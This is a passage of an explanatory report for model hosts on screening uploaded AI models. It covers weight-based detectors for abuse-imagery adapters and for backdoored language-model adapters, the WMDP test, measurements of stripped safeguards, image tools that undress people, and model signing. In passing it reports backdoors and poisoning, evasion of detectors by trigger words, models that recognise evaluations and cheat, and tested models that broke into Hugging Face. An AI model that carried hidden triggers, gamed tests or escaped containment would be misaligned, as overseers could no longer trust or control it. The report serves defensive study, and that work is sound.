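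Africa and colleagues applied the age classifier to 627 adapters for birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. The highest probability it assigned to each adapter averaged 0.367, barely above one third, and never passed 0.7, their threshold for a confident call. It also made no confident calls on 100 adapters trained on people without age labels, so it isn't simply detecting faces in the training data.

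Finding no errors in 627 trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.5%, and finding none in 100 trials is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that Civitai's users trained hundreds of thousands of adapters in a single month. If a host screened 200,000 adapters and wrongly flagged 0.5% of them, its staff would have 1,000 harmless adapters to review.

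The classifier can also miss adapters trained on a mixture of child and adult faces. The researchers made 270 such adapters, and the probability of "child" rose steadily with the share of children but passed 0.5 only when that share reached about 55%. A strict threshold could therefore miss an adapter trained on a smaller share. Deliberate concealment weakened the signal without removing it. For adapters that revealed the age they had learned only when given a trigger word, the AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.96 for children. The researchers found two other evasion techniques that were moderately effective, and withheld the details.

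### From laboratory adapters to real ones

Even a correct "child" flag is not evidence of abuse, because an illustrator of children's books might train an adapter that matches the child category perfectly. To find abuse adapters, a host would have to combine this signal with one for sexual content, but Africa and colleagues did not test their method on adapters that contain both. They say that success on harmless stand-ins doesn't guarantee success on the real target.

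Suriyakumar and colleagues tested the noise method more realistically, on 126 real abuse-imagery adapters for three image generators, which they accessed through authorised organisations. Their classifier recognised all 126. It wrongly flagged under 1% of ordinary adapters for two of the generators and 4.2% for the third, FLUX.1-dev, where practical and security constraints limited the researchers to four noise inputs. Classifiers that used the raw weights did worse on the same adapters, with AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.87.

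A related experiment shows that a weight-only classifier can score well by detecting a trait that merely correlates with the content. On adapters from Civitai, a raw-weight classifier separated adult content from other content with an AUROC of 0.920. But makers of adult adapters tended to choose larger ones, with a median rank of 64 compared with 32, and the classifier apparently relied on the size of the weight changes. When the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size, keeping their directions, the AUROC fell to 0.832. The AISI method should avoid this problem because u₁ does not depend on size, and the method's age score did not change after rescaling. It could still depend on some other, unnoticed habit of adapter makers, which only a test on real uploads would reveal.

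A host would also need a separate classifier for each base model, since the grids differ in size and number. AISI's main benchmark used Stable Diffusion 1.5, the base for only 4% of the 63,288 shared adapters AISI surveyed. The method worked about as well on two newer generators, with age AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.978, but the researchers had to train hundreds of new adapters for each on graphics processors. A host with little compute would depend on someone else to do this and publish the classifier, but could then screen each adapter with almost no compute.

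### Tampered adapters for language models

In February 2026, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*. They looked for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. They used three small models: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each model, they fitted a detector to 400 ordinary and 100 tampered adapters, then tested it on another 50 of each kind.

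The detector takes five statistics from each of four grids in a single layer, 20 numbers in all. One is the share of the change that lies along the leading direction:

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

For example, with invented singular values of 8, 1 and 1, E is 0.8, and with 4, 3 and 3, it is 0.4. The reasoning is that a simple rule linking a trigger to a response needs few directions, while ordinary training spreads its changes across more of them. The detectors classified all 300 test adapters correctly.

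The detector's perfect accuracy is weaker evidence than it sounds. The test used only 50 ordinary adapters per model, so the true rate of false flags could still be nearly 6%. The test adapters also closely resembled the ones used to fit the detector, with the same two kinds of trigger and the same sources of ordinary training data. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assumed that the attacker would not try to evade the detector.

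Three months later, Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, showed that such a result can fail to carry over to a larger model or a different adapter rank. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, one statistic perfectly separated 30 tampered adapters from 4 clean ones. The statistic measures how much the size of an adapter's changes varies across the network, and it took less than a second to compute. On the 7-billion-weight model from the same family, its AUROC was only 0.65, because the random starting point of training affected the statistic more than the tampering did. Even on the small model, the threshold for rank-16 adapters wrongly flagged every clean rank-32 adapter.

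Lelle also found that most measures of concentration in a few directions worked poorly, which casts some doubt on the February study's reasoning. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the February detectors each combined 20 numbers and learned from 500 adapters, whereas Lelle judged one statistic at a time and had only four clean adapters per Qwen model. Still, a host should not trust a published detector on a new base model, or on adapters of a different size, until somebody has tested it on them.

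### Cyber and biological ability

Nobody appears to have published evidence that inspecting a full language model's weights without running it can reveal how good it is at hacking or biology. A backdoor detector doesn't fill this gap because it looks for hidden triggers, which an adapter doesn't need to make a model better at writing exploits. Finding a trigger also doesn't show that the adapter adds any skill.

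The closest evidence concerns a harmless ability. *W2T* (Han, Neri et al., 2026) trained many adapters for Llama-3.2-3B on ARC-Easy, a set of easy science questions, and then trained a network to predict each adapter's score from its weights. On adapters the network had not seen, its predictions were off by only about a third of a percentage point on average. But all the adapters were trained on the same task, so the network only had to learn what successful training on ARC-Easy looks like. *W2T* also tried to infer which emotions an adapter's training texts expressed, and the AUROC was 0.61, where 0.5 is chance.

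Han and colleagues also used the network to search a mixed pool for adapters trained on particular tasks. On a scale from 0 to 100, the search scored 88 for programming but only 25 for school mathematics, where a plain comparison of weights scored 33. A host might one day use this kind of search to notice that an undocumented adapter was trained for programming, but it would still have to tell a dangerous coding adapter from an ordinary one. The researchers recommend treating these tools as "analytical aids rather than definitive judgments".

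To build the equivalent for exploits, a laboratory would need many adapters trained to write exploits, each with a measured score. So it would have to create the kind of adapters that hosts worry about and run all the tests that weight inspection is meant to avoid. AISI's use of stand-ins suggests that the laboratory could instead train adapters on something lawful, such as fixing ordinary bugs. This might work if those adapters changed the weights in a similar way, but it is not known whether they do.

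Another approach is to have a strong language model read the weights. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, a three-day project at the Alan Turing Institute in November. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of two small language models as plain text, did not let it run code, and asked which model had been poisoned. Astra was right in 10 of 10 attempts when the poison had been present throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when it came from a little extra training at the end. Random guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time.

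Astra also picked the malicious adapter from a pair in 23 of 32 attempts. The malicious adapters made a model lie or run a scam. Random guessing would score that high only about 1% of the time, but the 32 attempts reused the same four adapters, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. On adapters with backdoors, Astra did no better than chance. It never found a trigger or described what the tampering did.

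A host's task is harder than the one in this experiment. Goworek and colleagues told Astra that one of the two candidates was bad, but a host usually has a single upload that may be harmless. The poisoned models had 190 million weights each, and GLM-5.3 has about 4,000 times as many. Having a frontier model read even a small file as text also costs far more than the calculations on adapters.

Another difficulty, besides larger models, is that the adapter methods work on the change made to a base model. If the host has identified the parent of a full fine-tune, it can get that change by subtracting the parent's weights. *Watch the Weights* (2025) starts this way and extracts the leading directions from each layer, but then uses them to monitor the model while it runs.

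Subtracting the parent's weights from the upload's also removes whatever the two models share, which usually includes any latent ability. If someone strips the refusals from GLM-5.3, the difference between the two files reflects the lost refusals but not the skill at building exploits, which both models have. Even a perfect reading of the difference would not show how capable the upload is. To learn that, the host needs the parent's test record or a test that runs the model.

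## Running a small capability test

The cheapest way to test a model is to type a few plain requests and read the replies. A multiple-choice test costs more and gives a rough idea of how much the model knows. In an agent test, the model gets tools, such as a command line, and works through multi-step tasks. An expert study costs the most. Researchers recruit people, give some of them the model, and see whether those people do better than the rest.

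*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, an April 2026 review, collects prices for several kinds of test. It comes from the EvalEval Coalition, which encourages evaluators to share their results.

| Test | Cost for one model | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| A few plain prompts | Minutes of machine time | The model answers such requests |
| Reduced question test | 0.5% to 1% of the full test | Roughly how much the model knows |
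| Full question test | $85 to $10,926 for HELM, a suite of 42 sets of questions | How much it knows, more precisely |
| Agent test | $4 to $1,600 for 50 programming tasks | It can do such tasks in a controlled setting |
| Expert study | No standard price; one trial had 153 participants | People achieve more with the model |

HELM's dollar figures are the fees its makers paid in 2022 to use companies' models over the internet. Running models with downloadable weights took 540 to 4,200 hours of processor time, which would cost $1,350 to $10,500 at $2.50 an hour.

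Researchers later found that cutting HELM's computing by a factor of 100 to 200 still ranked the models in nearly the same order. That would bring the $10,500 test down to $53 to $105. The best published method for shrinking agent tests saves only a factor of 2 to 3.5, because the model has to carry out a long series of actions in full for every task. A $1,600 agent test would still cost at least about $450.

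A shortened test that ranks general-purpose models correctly may leave out the few questions on which a specialised fine-tune has improved. It is therefore safer for a host to shorten a test of the alleged ability than to use a short test of general ability.

One version of HELM starts with tests that need little compute and uses more only on the models that do best. A host can do the same and stop once further results would not change its decision. If a complainant alleges only that someone removed a model's safeguards, a few dozen requests to the model may be enough to check.

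The review found no general way to shrink tests that involve training a model, such as fine-tuning an upload to bring out a latent capability. A small host will rarely be able to run such a test, and when it hasn't run one, it should say so in its decision.

### What a very large model costs to run

The memory needed to hold a model, in bytes, is

M = N × b / 8

where N is the number of weights and b is the number of bits that store each one. A model with 750 billion weights, about the size of GLM-5.3, needs 750 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre processor, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill 9.4 of them. Ten would leave little room for the text that the model is working on, and rental companies usually offer H100s in machines of eight. The host would therefore rent two machines with 16 processors and 1,280 gigabytes in total. At the review's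 price of $2.50 per processor per hour, that is $40 an hour.

If loading the model and asking it 4,000 short questions takes two hours, the test costs $80, or $160 if the host also tests the parent. A host can afford this for a single disputed upload. The staff time to get two machines working together may well cost more than the rental.

An agent test on the same machines is another matter. If each of 50 tasks takes two hours and the machines can handle five at once, one pass takes 20 hours and costs $800. One pass may also be misleading, because agents are erratic. The review cites an agent that succeeded on 60% of tasks in a single run but on only 25% when it had to succeed eight times out of eight. Eight passes would cost $6,400 for the upload and as much again for the parent. (The running times in both examples are invented.)

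The host could halve the hardware it needs by compressing the model to 4 bits per weight, which would shrink it to 375 gigabytes and let it run on a single machine at $20 an hour. The compressed copy might be less able than the file people download, which would make a poor score harder to interpret, though a good score would still count. This isn't much of a problem for small models, since one with seven billion weights fits easily on a single H100, and the two-hour question test would cost $5.

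### The WMDP questions

The best-known question-based test for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), published in 2024. It has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge close to what an attacker would need, on the assumption that a model that knows this related material probably knows the dangerous material too. A host can therefore run the test without handling weapons instructions or hiring experts to mark the answers.

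Models also rarely refuse harmless questions, so the score gives some indication of knowledge even if the model has strong safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) takes a further precaution against refusals. Its software looks up the probability that the model gives to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the start of its reply, and counts the most probable one as the model's answer, even if the model would have refused.

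Some of the test's weaknesses show up in their results. The smallest Llama 3 model they tested, with one billion weights, got about 55% of the biology questions right, and the largest, with 405 billion, got about 85%. With four options, a model that knows nothing gets 25% by guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest blindly, its score is

s = k + (1 − k) / 4, so that k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

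which gives 40% for the small model and 80% for the large one. It is hard to believe that a model small enough to run on a phone has 40% of the knowledge that worries biosecurity experts. Probably many of the questions are ordinary biology, or the model can often pick the right option from its wording. Either way, a moderator should not read a WMDP score as the percentage of weapons knowledge that a model has.

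The test also leaves little room for stronger models to score higher. A model that anyone could download in 2024 already scored about 85%, so a similar score for a large upload in late 2026 is unremarkable. Because the questions are public, a model may also have been trained on them. Cisco's chief AI scientist, Amin Karbasi, raised this suspicion about security tests in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, saying that scores of 95% all round could mean companies are training on the benchmark.

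Choosing among four answers is also easier than writing one. When Dombrowski and colleagues removed models' safeguards by fine-tuning, WMDP scores hardly changed, but a judging model typically rated the altered models' written answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 points lower. The multiple-choice test did not detect damage that a user would notice. The cybersecurity questions are also limited because knowing about attacks is only a small part of carrying one out.

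### Compliance times accuracy

A model that knows a great deal but refuses to share it is less immediately useful to an attacker than one that answers. Dombrowski and colleagues, who work at the research organisation FAR.AI, combine the two in a single estimate:

effective dangerous capability = c × a

where c is the share of dangerous requests that the model complies with and a is its accuracy on WMDP. The "safety gap" is the difference between this figure for a model without its safeguards and the same model with them.

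In an invented example, a parent model complies with 4% of dangerous requests and answers 70% of the WMDP questions correctly, for an estimate of 0.04 × 0.70 = 0.028. An upload made from it complies with 90% and answers 69% correctly, for an estimate of 0.90 × 0.69 = 0.621. The safety gap of 0.593 comes entirely from the upload's greater compliance, with no gain in knowledge that WMDP can measure.

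To measure compliance, Dombrowski and colleagues had a language model write 1,111 open-ended requests: 283 about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. They released the requests without answers. Another language model judges whether each reply complies or refuses.

They applied the estimate to Llama 3 and to Qwen 2.5, a family of models from Alibaba. Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the biology requests, while versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy. The estimate stayed below 0.05 for nearly all the original models, whatever their size, but it rose with size among the models without safeguards because the larger ones were more accurate. Qwen 2.5 showed the same pattern. A developer that tested only its finished models, with safeguards in place, would have seen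 no sign of this increase.

The toolkit includes software for removing safeguards, but a host doesn't need it when the uploader has already removed them. The host only has to run the same measurements on the upload and its parent model. It should restrict access to the models' replies, because some may be accurate.

Multiplying compliance by accuracy gives a model that knows nothing but answers everything a score of 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, several times that of a knowledgeable model that usually refuses. Replacing a with k from the guessing formula would remove this effect, but the published figures were calculated with a. The product is also too high if models are less accurate on dangerous requests than on the harmless WMDP questions, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. Reporting compliance and accuracy separately is more informative, since they correspond to different allegations and possibly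 to different rules.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose a model gets 60% of 100 questions right, and that someone drew those questions at random from a much larger set. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.096

or about 10 points either way. On the full set, the model might score anywhere from 50% to 70%. With 1,000 questions the margin is about 3 points, and with 4,000 it is about 1.5. Halving the error takes four times as many questions.

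Carefully chosen questions can improve on these figures. According to the EvalEval review, the tinyBenchmarks project cut a general knowledge exam from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. It used item response theory, the method behind CAISI's scale of cyber ability, to pick questions that predict performance on the rest. But the prediction depends on a new model having the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses as earlier ones, which is least likely for a model trained on one narrow subject.

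The number of questions a host needs depends on the size of the difference it is looking for. If the parent refuses 27 of 30 harmful requests and the upload refuses 2, the sample is large enough to show that the safeguards are gone. An added ability may raise the score by only a few points, and 30 questions are too few to detect that.

The host can learn more from the same questions by giving them to both the upload and its parent. In another invented example, the parent answers 240 of 400 questions correctly (60%) and the upload answers 260 (65%). If the host has only the two totals, the formula used earlier for the 50 hacking tasks gives this 5-point gain a standard error of about 3.4 points. The gain is then about 1.5 standard errors and could easily be due to chance.

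Now suppose the host kept each model's answer to every question. The models were both right or both wrong on 360 questions. Of the other 40, the upload alone got 30 right and the parent alone got 10 right. If neither model were better, each of those 40 questions would be equally likely to favor either one, and the upload would come out ahead on 30 or more only about 0.1% of the time. The gain is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though the two totals alone could not have shown this.

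This works because a fine-tune and its parent agree on most questions, and those questions only add noise to a comparison of totals. Comparing the two models also deals with some of WMDP's faults, since both benefit if a question is easy to guess or appeared in the base model's training data. It does not help if the uploader trained on the test questions, because only the upload would then gain from them.

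A host that has only the parent's published percentage can't make this comparison without also running the parent. The EvalEval review criticizes evaluators for usually publishing a single number and discarding the individual answers, which makes others pay to repeat the test. If an institute kept the parent's answers and shared them with hosts, a host would need to run only the upload, which would halve the $160 bill for the 750-billion-weight model. The host would have to use the same question format and settings as the institute.

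### What a high score means

Evidence from biology suggests that a model can know a lot about a subject without being much practical help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model got 43.8% right on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in specialised laboratory work. Virologists answering questions in their own areas of expertise got 22.1%. But in a randomised trial with 153 participants, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks of the kind used in virus research, and they made only modest gains on intermediate steps.

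Novices may have lacked manual skill and the experience to recognise what had gone wrong, both of which are hard to get from written answers. Models seem to help much more when the work is all on a computer. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate on eight sets of computer-based biological tasks as novices with only the internet.

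The laboratory trial's result is not conclusive. A later analysis that Chan and colleagues cite argues that people have exaggerated the difficulty of hands-on work. The models in the trial are also more than a year old, and open models have improved a great deal since. A host can safely conclude that a high WMDP biology score shows knowledge that could contribute to harm. The score does not show that a user could complete the work, and a host would be wrong to tell an uploader that it does.

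The gap between knowledge and practical help is narrower in hacking, because a test can have the model perform the task itself. If an agent builds an exploit and software confirms that it works, the model has demonstrated the ability. But the test may still be easier than a real attack, as ExploitBench is.

Harder tests are expensive to make. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a test built on serious, unpublished vulnerabilities. EquiStamp would have to buy them for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with the Russian and North Korean governments. A host should wait for somebody else to pay for such a test.

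Hacking tests also need secure isolation. Axios reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing them, so even a laboratory with far more staff than most hosts failed to contain an agent. A host that can't isolate its test machines securely should use a specialist evaluator or rely on the parent's test record.

### What a low score means

A low score may only mean that the tester failed to bring out the ability, as in the Japanese institute's first run of GLM-5.3. Such failures are common in agent tests. The EvalEval review reports that faults in the test environment affected roughly 40% of runs on two agent benchmarks. In more than 60% of failed tasks, the agent's final answer broke explicit instructions, so some agents may have done the work but presented it wrongly.

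The software around the model, often called a scaffold, also affects the results because it determines which tools the model can use and how it plans its work. The review describes a 33-fold difference in cost between set-ups on identical tasks. Higher spending did not reliably produce better results, so a host can't treat it as proof of good elicitation. On one web-browsing test, one combination of model and scaffold scored 40% for $1,577, while another scored 42% for $171.

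A capable model may also recognise a test. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at the evaluator METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat and recognise when someone is evaluating them. A small host cannot easily rule this out, though it is less of a concern when a small model is answering multiple-choice questions.

Before a host accepts a low score, it should read a sample of the replies to check that the model was answering, and run the parent under the same settings. If the parent scores far below its published result, something is wrong with the set-up, and the upload's score can't be relied on either. If the parent does as well as expected and the upload does no better, the host has some evidence against the claim that the uploader added the ability. In its decision, the host should state the test, the number of attempts and the tools the model had, and conclude only that it found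 no gain under those conditions.

The simplest agent tests can also overstate a model's capability. The review mentions that a program that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in the original version of one such test. Checking what the model did, as well as whether it passed, guards against both kinds of error.

### Models that design proteins and genomes

Questions in English can't test many biological models. Evo 2, a genomic language model trained on about nine trillion DNA letters, reads and writes DNA sequences. Other models predict the shapes of proteins or propose new ones. None of them can answer a WMDP question, so recording this as a low score would be meaningless.

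Chan and colleagues distinguish several achievements that people often conflate: predicting what a sequence does, improving an existing one, designing a working protein, writing a whole genome, and producing a living organism with dangerous properties. A model may be capable of the first few but far from capable of the last. Researchers have used Evo models to design 16 viable bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, but no published study reports a new human pathogen that was designed with AI and confirmed in the laboratory to work. Anyone who complains that a model "designs viruses" should therefore specify which of these steps they mean.

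For some abilities, the evaluator can compare a model's predictions with existing laboratory measurements, such as data on how mutations change a protein. Designs are harder to judge because somebody has to build them to find out whether they work. A host has no laboratory and should not build such designs, so it needs a specialist institute to assess them.

The host can still consider a model's lineage. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. In a later study, researchers fine-tuned the model on such data and gave it a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity. If an upload's description says someone trained a biological model on data its developers had deliberately excluded, the host has good reason to seek expert advice, even if it hasn't run any tests.

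This will come up more often. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. It examined 57 leading tools in detail, and 61.5% of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source.

### A six-word test of image tools

A host can learn a lot from almost no testing, as an AI Forensics study of nine image tools on Hugging Face shows. For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant on 25 June 2026. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman, so that the test would not harm a real person, and a plain six-word request to show her topless. Seven of the nine tools undressed her, though the researchers made no attempt to get around safeguards. Stan notes that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests.

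Nine models are too few to estimate the share of all image tools that would comply. Even if they were a random sample, the true figure could be anywhere from 40% to 97%. But for each of the seven that complied, one picture was enough to show that the model could do it. For the other two, the researchers learned only that one particular request had failed.

They also used GLM-5.2 to review the source code of popular Spaces that produce images or video. In that review, 3% of the Spaces checked their output and none checked what users sent in. Finally, they put up image-editing Spaces that returned an error message instead of a picture, and recorded 1,081 distinct requests in a week. Another model classified 73% of the requests as sexual, and 83% of those as seeking to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture. The requests show that the demand is real, but someone who got an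 error may have tried again in different words, so the percentages may not match the share of users who made such requests.

On 30 July, two days after the study came out, Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive. In the letter, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), she cited WIRED's reporting on the company's response. Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and said it was working on the problem. It also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked what technical limits prevented this, what review Spaces went through before becoming public, and how many the company had found or removed. She requested answers by 20 August, and Hugging Face does not appear to have published any.

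In August, AI Forensics answered the general argument about feasibility with *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026; NCII is non-consensual intimate imagery). The paper reports that 83% of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces use Gradio, a toolkit with a built-in way for other programs to operate an application. Bouchaud and Faddoul built a system that tests such Spaces automatically. Existing software can check whether the output is sexual and whether it still shows the same face, and the system found several Spaces that could undress people.

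The method has limits, which they acknowledge. Someone has to choose how similar two faces must be to count as a match, nudity detectors miss some kinds of sexualised picture, and the check doesn't work for a celebrity's face when the user supplies no photograph. It also doesn't filter what each user types, so it doesn't fully address Hugging Face's reported objection. But a host that can find the offending Spaces can switch them off or require their makers to add a filter, without having to watch every prompt itself.

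Such a test could come to matter legally in the EU. In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a ban on AI systems that are designed to make intimate images of people without their consent, or that lack reasonable safeguards against it. The ban was due to apply from 2 December, though the Council still had to adopt it when Bouchaud and Semenzin wrote. It would be hard to argue that a tool has reasonable safeguards if it complies with a plain six-word request.

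### Tests that may be illegal to run

Testing a nudification tool on a photograph of a real person could be an offence. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that creating sexual images of people without their consent is illegal in the UK and in some American states. Using an invented face avoids this legal problem if the person depicted is an adult.

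A host should not test whether a model will produce child sexual abuse material, whatever precautions it takes, because the attempt itself is unlawful in the United States and several other countries. A moderator who enters a request only to see whether the model refuses could be breaking the law, even if the host expects the request to fail.

The UK has moved towards a supervised exception. In November 2025 the government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise selected AI developers and child-protection organisations to test models for this kind of material. A host could not rely on the exception without authorisation, and one that wants authorisation should first check which provisions are in force. Another option is an independent audit. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse imagery from the internet,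 says in its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026) that it is ready to audit models before and after release.

Everyone else can use only methods that never generate an image. The most developed are the weight-based and noise-based classifiers from AISI and from Suriyakumar and colleagues. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) proposes combining several such checks, including inspection of a model's parameters, but leaves testing the combination to future experiments. A host that has a credible report but no authorised tester should block the upload and refer the case to the authorities without trying to confirm the report.

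## What an uploader's statement can establish

Uploaders usually know things that a host would have to spend money to find out, such as which model they started from and what they trained it on. Asking them costs almost nothing. An attestation is a statement about a model's origin, contents or testing that the host can hold the uploader responsible for if it is false. Its value depends mostly on whether the host can check it and on what the uploader would gain by lying.

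### What to ask for

| What the uploader states | Can the host check it cheaply? |
|---|---|
| Parent models | Usually, by comparing weights, though not for an adapter |
| Merge recipe | Often, if the host has the parents' weights |
| Training data | Seldom |
| Purpose | Only against the title, the sample outputs and the uploader's other models |
| Tests run | Yes for question tests, no for agent tests and expert studies |
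| Changes to safeguards | Yes, with a few dozen requests to the upload and its parent |

False claims about how someone made a model are among the easiest to expose. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that the makers of Reflection-70B marketed it as a breakthrough fine-tune in September 2024, but outsiders compared weights and found that the claims did not hold up. Their tool, modelDNA, reports a conflict only if the uploader has named a parent model and the weights contradict it. It never counts an empty field as a conflict, so a host has good reason to require uploaders to fill in the field.

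Training data are much harder to check. An uploader can publish a dataset, but the host can't easily tell whether they trained the model on it, or only on it. The wording of the host's questions also matters. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find bugs, and this seems to have made it better at exploiting them too, so an uploader might answer "What were the data about?" truthfully and still mislead the host. A truthful answer to "Did you reward the model for attacks that worked?" is less likely to mislead.

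When an uploader reports test results, the host should ask for the model's answer to every question as well as the total score. It can then rerun a small random sample of the questions. If the uploader had invented 10% of the answers, a sample of 30 would include at least one invented answer about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96). The host would have to allow for some mismatches even when the uploader is honest, because a model can answer differently on different hardware.

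### What image adapters disclose

For AISI's study of image adapters, Africa and colleagues surveyed what uploaders disclose when they are mostly free to choose. They collected the descriptions, titles and tags of 63,288 adapters on one large platform, along with any training details stored in the files.

The model card was enough to identify the family of the base model for 98.1% of the adapters, but only about 21% had a full training record, including the training settings, information about the image dataset, and how often captions and trigger words appeared in it. Another 45% recorded only the base model, the length of training and one trigger word. The rest varied in what they recorded.

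Most of this difference came from the training software. One popular program writes a detailed record into every file it produces, while another writes very little. Two equally honest uploaders who trained similar adapters can therefore appear to differ greatly in openness. A host that treated a thin record as suspicious would suspect nearly half of all adapters because of the program their makers used.

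The researchers also searched the 13,224 full records for signs of a behaviour hidden behind a trigger. A rare trigger word appeared in 12.4% of them, but harmless adapters that depict a particular person or object also use such words. Only 22 adapters combined a rare word with a second warning sign, the use of ordinary material to preserve the adapter's normal behaviour.

The survey is weak evidence that hidden behaviour is rare, because the software writes the record on the uploader's computer, and the uploader can change it before uploading it. Someone hiding a behaviour would have good reason not to leave a full record of it, and the other 79% of adapters had no full record to search. The survey does show that a platform can get much more information from honest uploaders if the software they already use supplies it.

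### What a signature proves

A digital signature ties a file to whoever signed it. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a standard format for signing models, described in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025). The signer's software computes a cryptographic hash of every file in the model, including the weights and the configuration. It then signs a list of the hashes with a private key, which only the signer should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, recompute the hashes and compare them with the list. If someone has changed even one weight, the hashes won't match.

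A successful check shows that the files haven't changed since the signer signed them. The standard accepts self-signed certificates, which don't establish who the signer is. Compression changes nearly every weight, so a developer's signature on a base model doesn't cover the compressed copies that many people download. Whoever makes a compressed copy has to sign it themselves.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), distinguishes three kinds of signed claim. An integrity claim gives a model's hash. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model, and could include the parent model's hash. A property claim covers anything else, such as a test score. In each case the signature proves who made the claim and that nobody has altered it since, but the claim may be false. CoSAI expects people who discover a false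 claim to trust its signer less in future.

Software registries have more experience with this. Projects on PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, had already published more than 20,000 attestations when it announced support for them in November (PyPI, 2024). The basic kind shows that a package came from an authorised publisher, such as an automated build process attached to a particular code repository. The publisher's identity is tied to a short-lived signing key, and a public log records each signing. PyPI requires the body of this attestation to be empty, so it contains no claim about what the package does. PyPI's *Security model and considerations* warns that an attestation shows where a package came from "but not whether you should trust it".

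Attestations are still useful after an attack. Attackers compromised Ultralytics, a Python computer vision project, even though it used attestations. Martin-Jones, in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, reports that the attestations helped responders audit the malicious activity. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, describe a similar threat to model hosts, in which an attacker takes over a reputable account and publishes altered models under its name. If the attacker also controls the account's signing process, the signatures will be valid. Otherwise, a missing signature or a new signer gives the host a warning.

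Signatures add less in a dispute about capability, because the host already knows which account uploaded which file. They could still help hosts share work. CoSAI suggests that hosts check uploaders' claims and then sign claims of their own. One host could sign a statement that a file with a given hash got a given score on a named test, and a smaller host that trusts the first host would not need to repeat the test.

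Few uploaders sign anything unless they have to. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, measured signing during 2023:

| Registry | What it hosts | Signed | Valid, among those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Packaged applications | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Python packages | 0.2% | 48.4% |
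| Hugging Face | Models | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Maven Central was the only one of the four registries that required signatures. Docker Hub's signing tool automated most of the process, and the researchers found no invalid signatures there. PyPI dropped its older signature system partway through the year. News of major attacks had no measurable effect on how many people signed. On Hugging Face, where people sign individual changes instead of whole models, only 296 of about 1,240 signatures were valid. The site doesn't publish uploaders' keys, so Schorlemmer and colleagues could not find out why the others failed. On Maven Central and PyPI, over 99% of failures came from problems with keys, such as expired or missing ones. A host should therefore not take a failed signature as proof of tampering.

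### How accurate self-declarations are

Researchers have studied self-declaration in detail for phone apps. Apple introduced privacy labels in December 2020, and Google made a similar form mandatory in July 2022. Developers state what data their app collects and how they use it, and the store shows the answers to users. Apple says it has not verified them.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Lalaine*, ran 5,102 iPhone apps for three minutes each and compared the data each app sent with its label. They found errors in 3,423 labels, or 67%. Most of these left out some data entirely, and 1,628 gave the wrong purpose. The researchers had selected apps that used sensitive functions or whose label disagreed with their privacy policy, so the share among all apps is probably lower. But in a trial on apps checked by hand, the method found only about 61% of the errors, and 89% of the errors it reported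 were real.

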